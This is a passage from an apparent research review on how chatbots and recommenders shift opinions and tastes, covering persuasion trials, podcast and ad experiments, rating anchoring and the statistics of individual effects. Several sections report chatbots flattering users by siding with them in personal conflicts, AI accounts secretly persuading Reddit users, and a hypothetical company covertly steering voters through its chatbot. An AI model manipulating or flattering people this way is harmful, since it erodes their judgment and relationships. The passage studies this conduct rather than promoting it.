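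Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. A saving of a quarter to a half is large enough to matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the almost negligible cost of generating text might suggest.

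Tadepalli also takes the midterm results as evidence that AI persuasion fails outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads, and they might have lost by more. Ads also differ from conversations, so even if AI-generated ads were proven to fail, we would learn little about chatbots.

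The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have to compete for attention in the same way, since its users come to it. Kalla's covert condition comes closest to testing what such a company could do. The result is fairly reassuring about one policy over eight weeks, but less so about what small effects could do at scale. If the shift of 1 percentage point is real, it would mean a million people among 100 million users, and many elections are decided by smaller margins.

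The experiment also had the chatbot argue against whatever each participant believed. This is a sensible way to measure persuasion but would be a poor way to swing a vote, because converts in one direction would partly cancel out converts in the other. A company that wanted a particular result would push everybody the same way. It could also have the chatbot raise the subject itself, which would increase exposure but might annoy users or reveal the scheme. A more capable model might be more persuasive in the few sentences available to it, so the estimate for one custom-built chatbot may not hold for its successors.

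Kalla is right that survey experiments overstate the danger if we treat their results as forecasts for everyone with a chatbot. But they remain the better guide to what happens when someone has a long conversation about the subject being studied. How often people have such conversations varies greatly by subject.

### Subjects that come up without prompting

Shopping always gives a chatbot an opportunity to influence what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose a product with a chatbot's help, after researchers randomly designated one product in five as sponsored. More than half of participants chose a sponsored product even when they were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products. Without the warning, the share was 5.7 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

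Choosing the sponsored books at random makes the baseline unusually clear. Suppose a shopper would always pick the same book from a given list. If researchers pick a fifth of the list at random to be the sponsored books and nobody promotes them, her favourite has a 20% chance of being among them. The same is true of every shopper, whatever her tastes, so if shoppers choose sponsored books more than 50% of the time, that rate must come mostly from the promotion. But the 20% baseline doesn't identify which book any one person would have chosen without the promotion.

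The chatbots were much better at changing which product people chose than at getting them to buy it. Participants could keep the product or take cash, and the sales rate ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the conditions, with no significant differences, although the researchers had predicted that conversation would increase sales. Perhaps people are easily swayed between similar products when they care little which one they get, but are more careful when the choice costs them money. Changing an opinion about economic policy costs no money, but people may be more attached to that opinion than to a choice between two products they have just seen.

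The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts without authorization on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post their opinions for others to challenge. Users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed or significantly challenged their view. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. Nobody had paid these users to read the comments, so AI evidently does persuade people outside surveys. But they had asked for opposing arguments, and the count doesn't show how many would have changed their minds anyway after reading other people's replies.

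### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's opinion on a particular policy, but they may still influence people through the facts they select or by agreeing too readily. A *PNAS Nexus* study of 1,912 people found that history summaries written by GPT-4o with its default behaviour shifted readers' opinions compared with Wikipedia. The baseline was therefore another account of the same history rather than reading nothing.

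Chatbots' tendency to agree too readily may matter more for personal life than for politics. *Și-a căutat iubirea cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes Stanford University research, published in *Science* in March 2026, on what chatbots say about conflicts between people. The 11 models tested endorsed the user's side 49% more often than human respondents did. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, those who received overly approving answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to admit mistakes, apologize or repair the relationship.

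This kind of influence strengthens a view the person already holds, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot argued against the person's view. His comparison would also miss the effect of any flattery common to all of his chatbots. According to an internal OpenAI document cited in the same article, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations include requests for advice about personal life, and nearly half of those concern problems with other people. A typical user with 20 conversations a week would ask for personal advice about three times a week. The Stanford experiments show what approving answers can do in the short term, but the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of answers.

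*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that advice from ChatGPT-5.5 or from another person did not change how much people gave to charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with the chatbot, some with another person, and some with no one. The AI in the contest with human persuaders did raise donations, but it was arguing for giving. The difference suggests that a chatbot's goal matters as well as its skill, though the stakes and the charities also differed.

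The null result should not carry too much weight. With about 150 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect an effect of around 0.3 SD but not one of 0.1 SD. The procedure may also have hidden some of the advice's effect. Participants who received advice stated a provisional decision before the conversation, while the controls went straight to their final one. Someone who has just typed "£20" may stick to it to be consistent.

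A chatbot can also inform people without steering them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a traditional digital version of the guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions about the measures better. Both groups had the official information, so the gain comes from how the chatbot delivered it. In the HPV trial, by contrast, a chatbot did no better than a good page of text. A voter guide covers many measures, and a chatbot that can find the relevant passage may be most useful when the document is long.

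Even people who engage seriously with a chatbot may not behave differently afterwards. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports on chatbots that tried to get people who post toxic comments to reflect on their behaviour. Many were willing to talk, and some conversations became introspective. The quantitative results were less encouraging, so a developer who read only the transcripts might well have judged the intervention a success.

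### A month of daily conversations

Longer trials can measure whether people come to prefer the chatbot itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI, which provided data on their conversations. The researchers asked participants to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI for five minutes a day. Over the month, people became more inclined to discuss personal issues with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with a human, but only when their conversations turned personal.

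Everyone in this study was supposed to talk with an AI daily, so the study has no baseline for a month without one. Part of any change in participants' preferences between the first day and the last might have happened anyway, as half of Ana's did. For example, a new model release or a friend's recommendation could make someone more willing to confide in a chatbot.

Comparing kinds of conversation solves part of this problem. Suppose that willingness to confide in an AI rises by 6 points among people randomly assigned personal topics and by 2 points among those assigned non-personal ones. The 4-point difference is the effect of the topic, because both groups chatted with the AI daily over the same month. But if we instead group people by how personal their conversations became, the comparison is no longer random. Those who confided most may have already been warming to AI, or may have just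 lost touch with a friend.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments with a clearer baseline. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather share it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human partner was another participant. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

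Participants rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first asked for a human. Shi and colleagues therefore call these choices path-dependent, meaning that earlier experiences affect later decisions. However, the human was a stranger typing for five minutes, and most people would hope for better support from a close friend. The experiments show that brief contact can change a preference, but they don't show that AI can compete with an established friendship.

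If the preference lasts, it could increase exposure over time, because someone who likes confiding in an AI will do it more often. Shi and colleagues cite survey evidence that about 25% of people use AI for emotional support, and industry reports in which such support makes up only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. They also cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, which suggests that people tend to start these conversations unintentionally while using an ordinary chatbot for something else. The effect resembles a result from the 2018 Facebook trial, in which time away changed people's desire to use Facebook more than it changed their politics.

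### What would it take to withhold a chatbot?

Neither Kalla's trial nor the 28-day study took chatbots away from people who already used them. A chatbot version of the deactivation experiment would do this but would be harder to run than the Facebook trials, because someone paid to give up ChatGPT can still open Gemini or read the AI summary above her search results. Researchers would have to either allow this, and so compare ChatGPT with its rivals, or block every assistant on every device, including those built into search engines, phones and office software.

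Researchers would also need a way to check that participants complied. Unlike a Facebook account, a chatbot account has no public page, so they would have to obtain usage records from several companies or install tracking software. People who depend on a chatbot for their jobs would demand a large payment or refuse to take part, so the trial would provide the least evidence about some of the heaviest users. Restricting the ban to personal use would keep more of them in the trial, but their work conversations could still influence them.

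AI search summaries would be easier to withhold. A browser extension could hide them from a random half of participants while leaving the ordinary results in place, much as Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked posts on X without the platform's help. The other half would install the same extension with the hiding turned off. Some people might not notice, which would reduce the risk that they give the answers they think the researchers want. The extension would not cover searches on a phone app, though. People who lost the summaries would also probably click on more links, so the trial would compare reading a summary with reading the pages it summarizes.

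The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, a trial needs about 13,600 people in each of two groups, or about 6,800 if it adjusts for initial attitudes and they explain half of the variation in final ones. Without that adjustment, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people per group. Researchers would also have to decide which beliefs to measure, since an ordinary chatbot has no target policy. If the chatbot moved half of its users 5 points to the left and the other half 5 points to the right, the average effect would be zero.

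Even a well-run trial of this kind would use the withdrawn baseline, and so miss any lasting influence. Companies could get closer to the never-exposed baseline by withholding a new feature from some users at launch. For example, a company adding memory of past conversations to its chatbot could leave the memory off for 5% of users for a year, and survey both groups before the launch and every few months afterwards. This would measure the effect of the memory, but not of the chatbot those users already had.

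## Do recommenders change tastes, or only what people consume?

Companies constantly experiment on their recommenders, but they mostly record what people play, read or buy. Those choices depend on what the recommender shows people as well as on what they like.

Suppose a music app shows Ana 10 jazz tracks among every 100 in January, and she plays 5 of them. By June it shows her 30, and she plays 15. She now plays three times as much jazz, but nothing suggests that she likes it more. Dividing the jazz tracks she plays by the jazz tracks she sees works here, but not when the quality of the app's choices also changes. If the app had become better at choosing jazz, she might have played 20 of the 30 with no change in taste. If it had run out of good jazz, she might have played only 10 even though she had come to love the genre.

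The distinction matters for the penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose, which is meant for changes in what people prefer. If a recommender introduces Ana to a podcast she enjoys, her listening history changes even if her preferences don't. A developer who calculated the penalty from that history would penalize the recommender for making a useful suggestion.

### Giving both groups the same system afterwards

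One way to separate changes in taste from changes in consumption is to give randomly chosen groups different systems for a few months and then give everyone the same one. If the groups still behave differently, the difference must come from the earlier systems. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this last stage the post-period. They worked in Google's Search Ads group and wanted to know whether the ads people see change their willingness to click on later ones.

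The table shows invented figures for ad clicks per 100 searches on two versions of a search page, A and B. Version B shows more ads.

| Version used for the past three months | Clicks if the user gets A today | Clicks if the user gets B today |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| B | 9.0 | 11.7 |

An ordinary experiment compares people who have had A throughout with people who have had B throughout, and shows a gain of 1.7 clicks from B. This is the immediate gain of 3.0 from showing more ads, minus a loss of 1.3 because people have learned to ignore them. In the post-period everyone gets A, and the figure is 9.0 clicks for the group that had B and 10.0 for the group that had A. Three months of B have made people 10% less likely to click.

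Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to measure learning reliably by watching a gain change over time, as B's shrinks from 3.0 to 1.7 over the three months. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the search engine, and even small variations of this kind can hide the much subtler effect of learning.

The post-period gives no result until the treatment ends. Google therefore added a second experiment that gives B each day to a new random sample from a large pool of users who otherwise get A. The 13.0 in the table comes from these users. Comparing them with the long-term users of B, at 11.7, shows the same 10% loss while the experiment is still running.

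When an experiment ends and both groups move to the same recommender, they may still see different items if it learns from each user. Suppose one group spent three months on a feed full of jazz. The recommender will have a record of that group playing jazz and may keep recommending it. People can also change what they are shown, as they did on X by following new accounts. Comparing the groups after the experiment can isolate taste only if both choose from the same items, or at least if the recommender doesn't use data collected about them during the experiment.

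### How Google's users learned to ignore ads

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked people's willingness to click on ads through ten changes to the number of ads or the way Google ranked them. Each time, it moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate for all ten changes. On such a curve, the remaining change shrinks by the same fraction in each period. If half of the change happened in the first month, seven-eighths would have happened by the end of the third, and researchers could extrapolate the rest.

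People became less willing to click on ads after some changes and more willing after others. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) traces the difference to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by how relevant each ad was and how good its landing page was.

The researchers built models that predict the long-term change from measurements available early in an experiment, and used the predictions to judge proposed changes to Google's ads system. In 2011, Google added the long-term effect of showing each ad to the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order. The learning effects on smartphones were strong, so Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business.

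Fewer ads can be good for business, as the invented figures show. On its first day, B gets 30% more clicks than A, so a short experiment would favour it. But if three months of B lowered people's willingness to click by 25% instead of 10%, B would get 9.75 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than A despite showing more ads.

One objection is that Google tracked cookies, the small files by which a website recognizes a browser, rather than people. Many people clear their cookies, and those who keep them for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a flaw would be unlikely to produce effects that ad quality predicts so well. They also found that larger changes to the ads had larger effects, and they ran comparisons where no effect should appear. This is good evidence that the users had changed.

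But their tastes probably did not change. Someone who clicks on several useless ads for shoes comes to expect little from ads and gets into the habit of skipping them, but she may like shoes as much as ever. Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for whole groups, so their estimates do not show which users had formed the habit.

Companies also need to know whether an effect is still changing when a short experiment ends. People may use a new feature heavily because it is new, or avoid it until they get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quick way to check for this by measuring how the effect changes as users spend longer in the experiment. Microsoft has used the check in many experiments. If it detects learning, the researchers usually recommend running the experiment for longer. This can keep a company from launching a feature whose appeal will wear off. However,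 a lasting effect could still come from the feature itself rather than from a change in users.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, came closer to measuring taste with an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify, so the researchers could randomize them before their first exposure to podcasts there. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone had a "Podcasts to Try" row near the top of the app's home screen. For about half, a model chose ten podcasts based mainly on the music each person listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, gender and country.

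Personalization increased podcast streams by 29%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users, and made individual listening less varied. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of a person's listening in each category. Entropy is zero for someone who listens only to comedy, 0.69 for an equal split between comedy and news, and 1.39 for an equal split among four categories. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Listening also differed more from person to person in that group.

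Part of the drop in variety could come from a change in who was listening. Personalization raised the number of people who tried a podcast by 36%, and someone who tries only one will usually have an entropy of zero or close to it. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed something in either group, and still found a drop in entropy of 0.07. Nobody can observe who these people are, so the researchers had to infer it from limited information: age, gender and how long each person had held an account.

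The most relevant result for taste comes from parts of the app that the experiment didn't change, such as search and the user's own library. People in the personalized group streamed 10.5% more from these parts, and the variety of what they streamed there was 3.3% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own.

Streams from outside the home screen could also come from people returning to shows the recommender had introduced, without any change in their tastes. The row of suggestions disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast, so a woman who enjoyed the first episode of a recommended show might have found the second through search. Spotify would count that second stream as coming from outside the home screen, although she had discovered the show through the recommender.

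The follow-up data also count against a lasting change in taste. Holtz and colleagues tracked both groups until mid-July, about eleven weeks after the experiment ended. The differences between the groups in the amount and variety of their listening shrank quickly, and in some cases disappeared. In an appendix, they conclude that a short period of personalized recommendations does not seem to affect what people seek out in the long term.

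After the experiment, Spotify removed the row for a while, then brought back the personalized version for everyone in a less prominent place. Both groups saw podcasts about equally often during this period, so the comparison was fair, but they saw far fewer than during the experiment. A small difference in taste would therefore have been harder to detect.

Other field experiments have produced conflicting results even on the immediate effect on variety. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen and others, in which personalization on a news website narrowed what people read, including in sections that weren't personalized. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, recommendations either increased the variety of what each person consumed or left it unchanged. The studies used different algorithms and measured variety differently, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all recommenders.

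### Ratings that follow the prediction

Asking people how much they liked something avoids the problem of their having been offered different things, but a recommender can influence the answer. For *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and his co-authors ran laboratory experiments in which they showed participants a predicted rating for a television programme, sometimes artificially high or low, and asked for their own rating immediately after they had watched it. The participants' ratings moved towards the prediction.

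Later experiments found the same effect for films, songs and jokes. The review *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing a predicted rating by one star, on a scale from one to five, changes people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. It compares this to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen.

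The effect may be on what people report rather than on what they enjoy. Someone unsure whether a sitcom deserves three stars or four may choose four after seeing a prediction of 4.5, without having enjoyed the show any more. In the 2013 experiments, the effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. This suggests that they treated the prediction partly as information about the programme, as they might treat a friend's opinion.

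An experiment with money suggests that the effect is more than careless use of a rating scale. Participants named the price they would pay for songs, up to 99 cents, after seeing predicted ratings that the researchers had raised, lowered or left alone. An extra star in the prediction raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample of the song first. Participants may have felt differently about the songs a week later, and Adomavicius and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how long such effects last.

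The effect seems to come from the displayed rating. When the researchers showed participants a list of items recommended for them without ratings, they found no detectable effect on how people rated the items, but the effect returned when they added predicted ratings. The average rating from other users had about as much influence as a personal prediction, and showing both had no more effect than showing one. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about a video feed that just plays the next clip, but they apply directly to a shop that displays stars beside every product.

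Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a woman would have given a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4 and she gives it about 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 stars instead of 1. If the system learns from her rating, it will overestimate how much she likes similar films. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predictions to prevent this. Graphical displays reduced the effect more than numbers did, but none of the seven removed it.

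### Switching personalization off

If an algorithm creates a taste for some kind of content, that taste might weaken when the algorithm stops supplying it. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested this on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which she gives the pseudonym TipTop. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users received randomly selected posts instead of a personalized feed, while another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. The platform's terms of service covered consent, so participants did not have to volunteer and were more typical than people who sign up for a study.

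Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, which attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. The random feed reduced how many of these posts people saw by 27%, but it also reduced the time they spent on the platform by 35%. People shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, because they became 18% more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra concludes that people sought out posts that suited their existing tastes when the feed no longer provided them.

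This is decent evidence that a month without personalization does not remove an appetite for hateful posts, but much weaker evidence about whether exposure can create one. The users who had seen the fewest toxic posts before the experiment saw more of them on the random feed and did not share more of them. However, the increase was only from about 10 posts a month to 13, which is unlikely to change anyone's tastes.

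A survey of more than 8,000 of the users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. But these people had already used the algorithm, so the comparison uses the withdrawn baseline and would miss any influence that lasted after the algorithm was removed.

Kalra also used a mathematical model to estimate that reducing exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%. The model assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so this estimate is not evidence that they are.

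*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a recommender gives each item a score and converts it into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The true probability is a little further from 50% in the same direction, because seeing such items reinforces the user's opinion of them. Suppose the system predicts a 62% chance that a user will like a violent video, and the true chance is 69%. Because she likes such videos more often than predicted, the system raises their scores and shows her more of them. By then her preference has strengthened too, so the new prediction is also too low.

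Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this process never stabilizes. The proof depends on the gap between the true and predicted probabilities. If exposure did not reinforce the user's opinions, the gap would be zero and the system could learn what she likes and stop. The theorem therefore shows what would follow if tastes drift towards recommendations, but not whether they do. The researchers also ran an experiment on Facebook, where showing people fewer potentially objectionable videos increased engagement by up to 2%. This is useful to a platform worried about losing engagement by removing such videos, but engagement does not show whether anyone's taste for them changed.

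Companies can run large experiments on recommendations without measuring taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix trial with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix made one category, such as unscripted shows, more prominent at the expense of others. The researchers used the trial to check their model of how recommendations affect viewing. To find out whether the added prominence changed users' tastes, they would also have to compare the groups' choices after it ended.

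Holzleitner and colleagues (2025) added some personalization to the app of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten for more than a month (*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*). Readers used the app more and found their way around it more easily. The researchers did not measure whether personalization affected how many readers eventually left, because recommendations act with a delay and measuring this would have taken much longer.

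### How much of the change is in what people like?

Very little of this evidence shows that recommenders change what people like. They clearly change what people consume while the recommender is running, but most of the difference on Spotify disappeared once both groups had the same recommendations. Google's users changed too, most likely in their habits and expectations. The laboratory experiments measured liking most directly, but anchoring could explain their results without any lasting change in taste.

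The best evidence of a changed preference concerns the medium people use rather than its content. People reported using Facebook less after the 2018 trial, and Shi and colleagues found that people became more willing to confide in an AI. Both changes appeared when everyone had the same options. We can't tell from either result whether years of recommendations can make someone prefer thrillers to comedies.

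Recommenders may still change tastes over longer periods than these experiments covered. The Spotify experiment lasted two weeks and Kalra's lasted a month, but people usually acquire a taste for jazz or horror films over years.

Platforms already have groups of users who could provide a longer test. At the time of the podcast experiment, Spotify kept some users out of all home-screen experiments for long periods. Facebook has a similar holdout, which *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes as a way to measure the combined effect of many changes over time. A company could ask people from such a holdout and from the rest of its users to rate the same set of songs, with no predicted ratings or other recommendations on the screen. It could repeat the test a month later to see whether any difference lasted.

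A test of whether a recommender has changed people's taste in music needs songs that are new to everyone, because people often like a song better once they have heard it a few times. Suppose the recommender has played a lot of jazz to one group but not to the other. If the first group rates the jazz tracks it was played at 7 out of 10 and the other group rates them at 6, familiarity alone may explain the difference. If the groups also differ by a point on jazz that nobody has heard, the recommender has probably changed the first group's taste for jazz.

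## Can an average effect reveal what happened to one user?

Even if one group of listeners rated jazz that none of them had heard before a point higher on average than another group did, we would not know which listeners had changed. Everyone in the first group might have come to like jazz a point more, or a quarter of them might have come to like it four points more while the rest stayed the same.

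An individual effect can't be observed directly because nobody can see the same person both with and without the system at the same time. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Holland thought every way around it rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test. His "statistical solution" is to estimate an average effect instead, as almost all the trials so far have done. His "scientific solution" assumes, for instance, that a person responds today as she did last month, or that two people respond alike.

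### One trial result, two sets of people

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev from the first example each represent a quarter of a very large population, and researchers give the AI assistant to a random half of it. At the end of the year, people with the assistant have ratings of 30, 40, 60 and 70 in equal numbers. Half of the people without it have a rating of 40, and the other half have a rating of 50. The researchers know exactly how ratings are distributed in each arm, but not what rating each person would have had in the other arm. The table shows two ways of pairing the ratings that would produce these results.

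| Rating with the assistant | Pairing A: rating without it | Pairing A: effect | Pairing B: rating without it | Pairing B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (Dev) | 40 | −10 | 50 | −20 |
| 40 (Ben) | 40 | 0 | 50 | −10 |
| 60 (Ana) | 50 | +10 | 40 | +20 |
| 70 (Chloe) | 50 | +20 | 40 | +30 |
| Mean: 50 | 45 | +5 | 45 | +5 |

Pairing A is from the original example. In pairing B, the assistant affects Ana twice as much and lowers support for the tax among half of the population instead of a quarter. Researchers could not distinguish the two pairings even in a trial with a billion participants, because they can observe only one of each participant's two ratings.

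The results do rule out some effects for Ana, such as +40, which no pairing of these ratings can produce. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the tightest possible limits on how individual effects can be distributed when we know only the distribution of outcomes in each arm of a trial. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, we can work out the limits by hand.

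### How many X users did the algorithm change?

In the X trial, 25.2% of participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Call these shares p1 and p0. Every user belongs to one of four types:

- a, the share who would call the investigations unacceptable whichever feed they were assigned
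- b, the share who would do so only if assigned the algorithm
- c, the share who would do so only if kept off it
- d, the share who would not do so in either case

It follows that p1 = a + b and p0 = a + c. Assignment changes the answers of types b and c, and together they make up

b + c = p1 + p0 − 2a.

The trial estimates p1 and p0 but not a, so the question is how large or small a can be. It cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p0, and at that maximum the share changed is |p1 − p0|. It also cannot be negative, so the share changed is at most p1 + p0. If p1 and p0 add up to more than 1, some people must say "unacceptable" in both cases, because the two shares cannot fit into one population without overlapping. The overlap is at least p1 + p0 − 1, which limits the share changed to 2 − p1 − p0. Putting these together gives

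|p1 − p0| ≤ share changed ≤ min(p1 + p0, 2 − p1 − p0).

On X, assignment to the algorithm changed the answers of between 5.6% and 44.8% of these users. This range is calculated from the published shares, and Gauthier and colleagues do not report it. The table shows the two extremes per 1,000 users.

| Would call the investigations unacceptable | Fewest people changed | Most people changed |
|---|---|---|
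| With or without the algorithm | 196 | 0 |
| Only with the algorithm | 56 | 252 |
| Only without it | 0 | 196 |
| In neither case | 748 | 552 |
| Total changed | 56 | 448 |

Chance widens the range further. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the difference between the two shares at 5.5 points (the rounded shares differ by 5.6), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2. If the sum of the shares has the same margin of error, the true lower limit could be as low as about 1% and the true upper limit as high as about 50%.

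The top of the range is hard to believe. It would require that there be nobody who considers the investigations unacceptable regardless of their feed, and some committed Trump supporters must. The real figure is probably much closer to 5.6%, but we infer this from what we know about people's political loyalties, not from anything the trial measured. The researchers asked about the investigations only at the end, so they could not check how many people had changed their answers since the start.

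We can do a similar calculation for one user. Suppose a woman was assigned the algorithm and now calls the investigations unacceptable. The chance that she would have answered differently without the algorithm is b/p1. Since b lies between 5.6% and 25.2%, that chance is between 22% and 100%. If she does not call them unacceptable, the chance that the algorithm is the reason is between 0% and 26%. Neither range is much help in deciding whether the algorithm changed this particular woman.

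### Narrowing the range with what we know about people

An average effect of zero doesn't show that a change affected nobody. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a test of two versions of a website in which each version gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The change may have affected no one, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop, so the share of users affected could be anything from 0% to 100%. Kallus argues that a change therefore can't be called harmless just because its average effect is zero.

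Information about users can greatly narrow the range. In the X example, suppose a survey before the trial had identified the quarter of users who strongly support Trump, and that 90% of them call the investigations unacceptable with the algorithm and 70% without it. Suppose the figures for everyone else are 3.6% and 2.8%. These invented numbers average out to the real 25.2% and 19.6%. At least 60% of the strong supporters must give the same answer with or without the algorithm, so it can have changed the answers of at most 40% of them. For everyone else, the limit is 6.4%. Across all users, the upper limit falls from 44.8% to 14.8%.

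Taking users' characteristics into account can also raise the lower limit on the share who were harmed. If a new feature makes men 10 points more likely to renew a subscription and women 10 points less likely, the average effect in an evenly split population is zero, but the feature must have put off at least a tenth of the women. Kallus found something like this in data from a French experiment that offered unemployed people either standard benefits or access to counselling from a public or private provider. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without information about the participants, it was possible that the move would harm nobody, but when he took their characteristics into account, he could show that some people would be worse off.

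But he could not say which people. Kallus also proves that, in general, even unlimited data cannot determine the exact share of people a change would harm. The exception is when all people with the same measured traits give the same answer in at least one arm of the trial. For example, if every user of a given age, party and history would reject a statement without the algorithm, then the algorithm must have changed the answer of any such user who accepts the statement with it. Few opinions are that predictable, but something very rare might be, such as a user who has never mentioned a particular conspiracy theory suddenly describing it in detail. Researchers would still have to rule out other sources.

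### Average effects for people like Ana

Researchers more commonly estimate a conditional average effect, which is the average effect among people who share measured traits. For Ana, this might be the assistant's average effect on women in their thirties who vote for her party and started the year at around 40.

Researchers often look for such differences with a causal forest, which combines the results of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the trial's participants. Each tree splits its sample on the trait that best separates people with larger average effects from people with smaller ones, then splits the resulting groups in the same way. It might divide people at age 45, then divide each age group by party. The splitting ends with small groups called leaves, and the tree estimates the effect in each leaf by comparing the treated and untreated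 people in it.

*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) explains that predicting how much a treatment will change a person's depression score is harder than predicting the score itself. Researchers can check a predicted score against the actual one, but they can't check a predicted effect this way because nobody has observed any one person's effect. They can check only whether the groups a model identifies differ in their average effects. Many causal forests also use separate participants to choose the groups and estimate their effects. Otherwise, a group that stood out by chance would get an exaggerated estimate.

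*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes the conditional average as the best any model can do, and interprets it as the effect for any individual with the same traits. It is the best guess for Ana if we know only her traits. But suppose the assistant raises support for the tax by 15 points for 60% of people with her traits and lowers it by 10 points for the other 40%. The conditional average is then +5 points, although the effect is not +5 for anyone in the group.

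*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field study that used causal forests to estimate the effects of structured repayment, including on borrowers who would not have chosen it. Among those borrowers, only 1% of the estimated conditional average effects were negative. The paper cautions that this figure describes averages among people with similar characteristics, so it doesn't show that requiring structured repayment would harm only 1% of them. In the invented group above, the assistant lowers support for 40% of people even though the average effect is positive.

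The confidence interval around a conditional average can be narrow even when individual effects vary widely. If a trial had a million people like Ana, the interval might run from 4.9 to 5.1, while the individual effects remained at +15 and −10. A range for one person's effect would still have to run from −10 to +15. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz, 2026) estimates conditional averages, then calculates prediction intervals for individual effects in a separate step.

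Grouping people by more traits makes the members of each group more alike, but it also makes the groups smaller. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million possible combinations, far more than the number of people in most of these trials. Causal forests merge combinations for which the treatment effects seem similar, so Ana's estimate would come partly from people who differ from her in many ways.

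The X trial was too small even to split simply by party, according to Gauthier and colleagues. The confidence interval for the 0.12 SD effect on political attitudes implies a standard error of about 0.043 SD. By a rough calculation, splitting that sample into two equal groups would give the difference between the groups' effects a standard error of about 0.087 SD. The effects would have to differ by about 0.17 SD, more than the whole average effect, to be statistically distinguishable. With ten equal groups, the margin of error for each group's effect would be about 0.27 SD either way.

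Average effects can still give some clues about who changed. The algorithm had a larger effect on agreement with criticisms of the Trump investigations that fewer people in the control group shared. Gauthier and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was concentrated among more loyal Trump supporters. That would help researchers decide whom to study next, but it does not identify which supporters the algorithm changed.

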